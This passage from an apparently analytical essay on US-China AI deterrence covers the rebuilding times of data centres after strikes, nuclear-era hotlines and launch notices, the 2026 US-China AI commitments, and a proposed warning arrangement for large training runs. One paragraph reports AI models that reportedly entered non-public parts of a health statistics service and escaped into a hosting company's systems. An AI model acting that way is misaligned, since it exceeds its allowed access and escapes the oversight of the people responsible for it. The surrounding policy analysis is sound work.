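| 6 months | 2.3 to 4.7 months |
| 12 months | 4.7 to 9.3 months |

A site that took four months to replace would suit a six-month lead. If the lead shrank to three months, the same site would be a dangerously attractive target. If the lead grew to twelve months, the threat of a strike would no longer stop the leader at 0.6. One good research result can change the lead, but changing the rebuilding time requires building or giving up capacity. If a rival came to fear a loss twice as great, the range of suitable rebuilding times for each lead would halve.

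Governments would struggle to hold rebuilding times within such a range even if they agreed on one. They could ban bunkers, but a company that built ten ordinary data centres instead of one would recover from a strike much faster without breaking the ban. To preserve the threat that MAIM depends on, governments would have to limit spare capacity too, and most of that capacity does ordinary commercial work until its owner needs it for something else.

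Frelinger and Mueller avoid the dilemma by not trying to deter a dash. Mazarr takes a similar approach because he expects gradual progress, with no single advance that would let one country dominate the other. The anonymous reviewer's best objection is that AI might improve itself so quickly that riding out the transition "may merely postpone strategic irrelevance," in which case resilience would have protected the winner's project while its lead grew.

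If progress is gradual, quick rebuilding seems clearly better than slow rebuilding. It makes peace less dependent on spies judging a rival's progress correctly, and their record with China, Iraq and Iran gives little reason to rely on them. If progress is sudden, the case for slow rebuilding is stronger in principle, but it would help only if the rival noticed the jump and struck before the leader copied the finished model elsewhere.

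Cost may push governments towards cyber and physical defences, the measures that MAIM's supporters like least. The anonymous reviewer says Frelinger and Mueller describe their strategy as relatively cheap, and doubts that it is. The American Security Project estimates that closing the gaps in American AI infrastructure by 2030 would take at least $500 billion more for computing, partly to provide redundancy, and $2 billion for cyber and physical defences. This comparison overstates the cost of redundancy because the new computing would earn money, but a government with a tight budget would probably still start with the defences. Mueller also expects private companies to resist giving up efficiency for resilience unless someone convinces them of the need.

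### When one side rebuilds faster

If the two sides rebuild at different speeds, an exchange of strikes changes the lead by the difference in their rebuilding times. Suppose the leader would have finished in month 6 and the rival in month 12, and that the leader needs 3 months to rebuild and the rival 18. After each destroys the other's site, the leader finishes in month 9 and the rival in month 30, so the lead grows from six months to 21. With the rebuilding times reversed, the rival ends up nine months ahead. Equally exposed sites therefore don't deter both sides equally, and the side that rebuilds faster might welcome the exchange.

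China could take much longer than the United States to replace AI chips destroyed in a strike. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect China to make only 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2026. They estimate that in 2025 about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States and 14 percent in China. If each country lost a tenth of its clusters and could replace the chips only from its own production, China would need roughly 9 to 19 times as long, even though it would have lost much less. Imported chips would narrow the gap, and a war over Taiwan, where factories make many of the chips that American companies design, could remove much of the American advantage.

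China has a large advantage in power. It generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, and its government can override local opposition and speed up permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. After a strike, American developers would probably wait longest for power equipment and Chinese developers for chips.

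Each country can also slow the other's recovery. American companies buy circuit boards, optical components and cooling equipment from China, according to the American Security Project, and Chinese factories make many critical parts for transformers. China could stop selling these after an attack, much as the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Estimates of rebuilding time that assume peacetime deliveries are therefore probably too short, and neither government can be sure how long the other would need.

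The United States could reduce its own delay by keeping reserve capacity in allied countries, which Mueller suggests as one form of redundancy. But its allies may lack the generating capacity to host much of it. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts of AI data centres would take up about half of France's generating capacity and 90 percent of Britain's. Both countries could still host a few gigawatt-scale sites, enough to restart one large project but not to replace a large part of the American industry.

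China would have good reason to reject an agreement that left both countries' sites equally exposed. If it expected to take years to replace its chips, it would want to bury or scatter them. An agreement could try to correct the imbalance by letting China keep a larger reserve of chips. This would be the AI version of Schelling's padlock, but the United States would have to supply or tolerate chips that its export controls are meant to keep out of China.

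## Shared warning in place of unilateral strikes

The United States is unlikely to supply China with spare chips so that both countries could recover equally fast from a war, but it might be willing to share information. In a shared warning arrangement, rivals give each other information that could make a strike seem unnecessary. Nuclear powers have used such arrangements since 1963, with mixed results.

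### The hotline and the launch notices

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Ruhl (2024) recounts in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, had to give his telegrams to a messenger and hope that he went straight to the telegraph office. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line for typed messages between the capitals.

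The hotline let Washington quickly explain an ambiguous military movement during the Six-Day War of 1967, but it also let Moscow make a threat just as quickly. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. Soviet forces could have seen the aircraft without knowing their purpose. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Premier Kosygin that they were going to investigate the attack. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

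Later agreements specified what the two sides had to tell each other. Under the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, each promised to report at once any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to give notice of missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, where staff exchange standard messages around the clock. A 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and target area of every long-range missile test.

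The launch notices have lasted surprisingly well. In 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and stopped sending the notices it required. But it said it would keep giving launch notices under the 1988 agreement. These notices take little effort to send, reveal little that satellites would miss, and reduce the risk that the other side will react to a test out of fear. An AI arrangement would be more likely to survive a period of bad relations if its basic messages were as easy to send and revealed as little.

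### The 1995 rocket and the centre that never opened

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers could see within minutes that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Some specialists doubt that anyone came close to ordering a nuclear launch, partly because relations with Washington were good that winter.

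Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. If a notice has to pass through four offices and each forwards it nine times in ten, it arrives 66 percent of the time. Notice of an AI training run could fail the same way if it went to a foreign ministry while intelligence analysts elsewhere were watching the data centre. An agreement should therefore name the people who must receive each notice, and the two sides should test delivery regularly.

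The Joint Data Exchange Center would have dealt with this problem more directly. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open it in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would watch together, almost in real time, the missile launches that either side's sensors detected. Russia's warning satellites had gaps, so American data would have made Russia less likely to mistake something harmless for an attack. The plan applied the idea of Schelling's padlock, in which one partner pays to improve the other's security. A temporary version had already run in Colorado over the New Year of 2000, when both governments worried that computers might mishandle the date.

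The Moscow centre never opened, so no crisis tested the idea. The two governments argued over taxes and over who would be liable for accidents during the work, and relations then worsened over missile defence. The centre required a building, shared equipment and years of goodwill, which made it harder to set up than launch notices, which needed only a form and two existing offices.

### India and Pakistan's lists

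The nearest existing model for a pledge about AI sites is the agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. It followed years in which Pakistan feared an Indian raid on its enrichment plant at Kahuta. The two countries' leaders reached a verbal understanding in 1985, and their governments signed the agreement on 31 December 1988. Each government promises not to carry out, encourage or take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. The agreement covers reactors, fuel and enrichment plants, and places that store significant amounts of radioactive material. Every 1 January, the governments exchange the latitude and longitude of their sites.

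The agreement has no inspectors or penalties, and it doesn't require either side to explain what happens at a listed site. The lists are secret. After the first exchange of lists in 1992, each government reportedly suspected that the other had left out an enrichment plant. Even so, they kept exchanging lists through the Kargil war of 1999, the long mobilization of 2001 and 2002, and the air strikes of 2019.

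In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and suspended a river-water treaty, and Pakistan claimed the right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India. India bombed targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and by 10 May the two countries were attacking each other's air bases. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported no radiation release from any Pakistani nuclear facility, and there is no good public evidence that either country deliberately attacked a nuclear site covered by their non-attack agreement.

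India did strike near sensitive places. It hit the air base at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan may store nuclear weapons. The Indian air force denied hitting the hills, but an analyst of satellite images later identified what he considered an impact mark there. Because the lists are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Pakistan's list included any place in the hills. India also hit an air base close to the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear forces. The pledge does not cover ordinary air bases, even if an attack on one could make the other side fear for its nuclear weapons.

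The two governments exchanged lists again on 1 January 2026, while the water treaty was still suspended. The agreement therefore survived a short war, but it is probably only part of the reason the sites stayed safe. Bombing a reactor could spread radiation across the border and provoke nuclear retaliation, and neither country needed to hit one to achieve its aims that week. India did not believe that a Pakistani plant was days from producing something that would end Indian independence, and the pledge has never been tested by the kind of temptation to attack that a decisive training run would create.

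India and Pakistan have used their military hotline inconsistently. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. India explained the accident publicly two days later, and Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline immediately. In May 2025 the two countries used the hotline to arrange a ceasefire. Officials may not use a hotline when they are embarrassed or unsure what has happened.

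### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China had two publicly known crisis lines, a government line from 1998 and a military line from 2008. Ruhl reports that American officials used the military line in 2020, after learning that Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley reportedly told his Chinese counterpart, "I'm going to call you ahead of time," if the United States were going to attack. But China did not respond to crisis calls during the spy balloon incident of 2023. Most communications on these lines are secret, so it is hard to tell how often they have helped.

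President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, reports that they agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI under Trump's administration. The two countries' teams held them shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

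The September visit produced written commitments, which the two governments published in parallel statements. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents. The White House's wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), was nearly identical, except that it used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy observe in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

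| Commitment | Form | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI Dialogue | Both governments' September statements | Its detailed agenda |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' September statements | Staffing, what counts as an incident, and what follows an alert |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication | China's September statement, which promises to conclude one | Its terms |
| AI "always under human control" | Xi's remarks in September | What this would require |
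| Human involvement in major military actions | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the November talks | How either side would apply or check it |

Bessent has described the incident channel in more detail than the written statements do. He said either government should be able to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. But shortly before the November summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public documents did not specify who would staff the channel or what would require an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's argument, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared rules for reporting and responding, a technical accident could look like an attack.

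Two recent incidents make that risk easier to imagine. OpenAI said that during training and evaluation in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. The Center for International Security and Strategy also cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an American model entered a Chinese government network by accident, officials there might reasonably suspect espionage or sabotage. Warning them quickly could help, especially if the warning included technical details that let China identify and block the model. A warning without evidence would be less convincing, because a spy agency could also claim that its intrusion was an accident.

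Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how human control would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

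None of these commitments requires either country to tell the other how close it is to a decisive AI. A training run that goes as planned is not an incident, though it may be what a rival fears most. An alert that a model has escaped human control could increase that fear by showing how capable the model is. The incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it was not designed to settle doubts about whether a country is rushing to build a decisive AI.

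Extending the arrangements that far would be politically difficult. Sarah Kreps, whose case for faster AI development appeared earlier, told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing. The article quotes a remark Trump made in September, the month of the summit: "Whoever wins with AI wins." Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization was more hopeful, telling ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that regular contacts between officials and armed forces could make stability more durable. The launch notices partly support him, since routine work by officials outlasted the good relations that produced it.

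### A warning arrangement for training runs

An arrangement for AI could combine several writers' proposals with existing arms control measures. The deadlines and numbers below are only examples.

As a first step, governments would notify each other of large training runs. Ruhl suggests an AI version of the 1971 agreement that would require such notices, as the original did for missile launches. A month before a run, the owner's government could report the run's general location, approximate compute and expected dates. It could report again if the run grew beyond the stated size. Governments would first need to get this information from their own companies. When Ruhl wrote in 2024, an American executive order required large developers to report some runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

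Notice of a training run's size would not be enough, because an efficient developer can do more with less compute. The two governments would also need to agree on capability tests. CNAS recommends tracking performance thresholds as well as the inputs to AGI, though its recommendation is about American monitoring. The most relevant tests would measure whether a model can do AI research without human help. Developers would run them on checkpoints at agreed points in training, perhaps after each quarter of the run. Bessent has proposed discussing checks on advanced systems before release, but these could come too late for crisis stability, because a developer can use a finished model internally for months before releasing it.

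If something still looked wrong, a government could send a query that the other side had to answer by a deadline. The Vienna Document, a European security agreement, provides a precedent. It lets a state worried about unusual military activity ask for an explanation, and the other state must reply within 48 hours. Ukraine used this procedure in February 2022 to ask about Russian forces near its border. Russia missed the deadline and invaded less than two weeks after the request. Its failure to answer was a useful warning sign, but the procedure could not stop a government that had decided to attack.

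A query is most useful when honest governments nearly always answer. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival's training run is decisive. It expects a satisfactory answer nine times in ten if the run is harmless and three times in ten if the run is decisive. A satisfactory answer would lower its estimate to 25 percent, well below the 47 percent threshold for striking an exposed site. Silence would raise it to about 88 percent.

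If owners of harmless projects answered only half the time, silence would still raise the estimate to 58 percent, enough to justify a strike. A harmless project would then be at risk of a strike half the time instead of one time in ten. China's past failure to respond on crisis lines is therefore a serious problem for this design. The two governments should practise with unimportant queries before a dangerous one comes up.

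Some answers will leave doubts, so specialists from both countries could examine the evidence together, as officers would have done at the Joint Data Exchange Center. They might meet in a third country and review the same test results and records of the run. They would not have to reach the same conclusion. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could slow it.

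The last step is a pause while the specialists work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends that governments prepare the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development internationally. A temporary halt to one run would be a much smaller step. Companies have already slowed down voluntarily. According to ABC News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also slowed his company's development. But Amodei warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead, so a company would probably accept an enforced pause more readily if Chinese developers faced the same rule.

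The earlier example of a 100-day run with a checkpoint at a reserve site shows what a pause could do. On day 20 the rival thinks there is an even chance that the run is decisive, and expects to gain 1.5 by striking at once. If it expects to learn whether the run is decisive only on day 70, it strikes on day 20, because a strike on day 70 would delay the model by just 40 days, which would avert a loss of 20 but lose the rival 21.

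Now suppose the owner agrees to pause on day 50 until a joint assessment is complete. The result still arrives on day 70, but the run is no further along than it was on day 50, so waiting is again worth 4.5 to the rival, more than striking on day 20. The rival can still strike, but it no longer has to do so before it knows the facts. Better still, the owner could agree in advance to stop if the run failed the assessment, and then neither side would need a strike.

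A 20-day pause that idled a 500-megawatt site could cost the company almost $670 million in revenue, based on the earlier estimate of nearly $200 million a month for 100 megawatts. The company could recover much of this by letting customers use the chips during the pause. Repeated pauses are a bigger worry, because a rival six months behind could erase the leader's advantage by forcing nine pauses of 20 days. The agreement would need a limit on pauses, and perhaps a rule that a government which demands one must pause a comparable run of its own.

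All of these deadlines would be too long for a fast-moving accident. Ruhl imagines an AI from a third country making money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, which might leave Washington and Beijing only minutes to cooperate. They would then need something like the hotline, with technical staff on duty who have the authority to act. A training-run query with a 48-hour deadline could go through slower channels.

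### False reports

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Commanders began planning to intercept the ship. The report was false, and its author had used AI in preparing it, according to sources quoted in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). A false report about a rival's training run could do more damage, because it could lead a state to bomb a data centre, which is harder to undo than stopping and searching a ship.

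Under a shared warning arrangement, a report like this would lead first to a query. Requiring a second, independent source before anyone demanded a pause would also help. If each source mistakes 5 percent of harmless runs for dangerous ones, both would make that mistake on only one harmless run in 400. This benefit disappears if the second source is summarizing the first one's report, or if both rely on the same AI system.

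A government might falsely claim to be alarmed in order to learn about a competitor's work or slow it down. It could also flood the channel with so many questions that the other side missed an important one. A small annual allowance of urgent queries would discourage governments from wasting them, but a government that used up its allowance before the year ended might have no way to raise a real fear. It would be wise to let governments ask extra questions that carried no right to demand a pause.

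### Secret projects

Notices and tests cover only the runs a government declares. An AI developer could copy Iraq's deception after the Osirak raid by reporting its commercial runs while training its most dangerous model in an undeclared building.

Counting chips would help, but even a very good count could miss many of them. If inspectors could account for 95 percent of a country's five million advanced AI chips, the remaining 250,000 could be enough for a very large training run. Some could have been smuggled, broken or put in storage, so the gap would not prove that the country was cheating. Inspectors would have to combine the count with evidence of power use, construction and the movement of staff.

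Still, if a government has listed every large AI site and its rival finds another, the omission is stronger evidence of bad intentions than the building alone would have been. This could deter cheating, but it could also make a careless omission dangerous. India and Pakistan must report changes to their lists of nuclear sites but have never let inspectors check them, and their agreement has survived partly because neither insists on proof that the other's list is complete. Two governments worried about a decisive AI would have less reason to tolerate such gaps.

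### Commercial secrets

Developers would resist any arrangement that showed competitors their methods. A notice of a site's location and approximate size would reveal little, since most large sites are already visible in satellite images. Test results are more sensitive, because a rival that learns a modest training run has automated AI research knows the goal is within reach and may spend more on pursuing it.

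Records of the training run would be the most sensitive, but inspectors may not need to take them away. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips store occasional fingerprints of the model during training. Each fingerprint is a short string that is computed from the model's weights but does not reveal them. The developer later provides a record of how it trained the model, and inspectors rerun small parts of the training to see whether the results match the fingerprints. They could do this on computers that both governments had checked and that had no outside connection.

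This would reduce theft but not eliminate it, since inspectors could still learn something useful from what they saw. It also checks only chips that keep the fingerprints, so it would miss a secret site that used other hardware. The two governments would have to decide how much commercial information they were willing to risk to prevent a war. Their companies would probably want to risk less, especially if a leak could give a foreign competitor a product worth billions.

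### Telling an attacker when to strike

A government can announce a missile test without making it a target, because a missile test is not worth attacking. Announcing a training run can make it a target. Suppose a rival knows that an American run is under way at one of five similar sites but cannot tell which. If it attacks one at random, its chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.18. Even if the run is certain to be decisive, the attack averts an expected loss of only 9 for the rival and causes it a loss of 21. A notice that names the site restores the original threshold, so attacking is worthwhile for the rival if the probability that the run is decisive exceeds 0.47.

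Notice of the finishing date could be just as useful to an attacker. A rival that expected another 200 days might learn that it had only 20. If the owner kept no checkpoint elsewhere, the rival would also know how long it could safely wait before attacking.

Notice of a run also helps the rival target it, so the rest of the arrangement has to reduce the rival's fear enough to outweigh that risk. Tests and quick answers to the rival's questions can do this for harmless runs, which are probably the great majority. But if a run might be decisive, honest tests would make the rival more afraid. The run's owner would foresee this and might stop reporting, which would also alarm the rival. Without an agreement to pause or stop such runs, warning could make the most dangerous moment worse.

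The first notice could give a region and a range of dates, with the exact site known only to the joint assessment team. Iran's complaint that inspection data could guide further attacks suggests that a frightened government would have little trust even in that team. The owner could also report that it had stored recent checkpoints at several other unnamed sites. If the rival believed this, it would expect a late strike to achieve little. But MAIM depends on the rival's ability to set a project back, so its supporters would have to accept a weaker threat in exchange for a safer notice.
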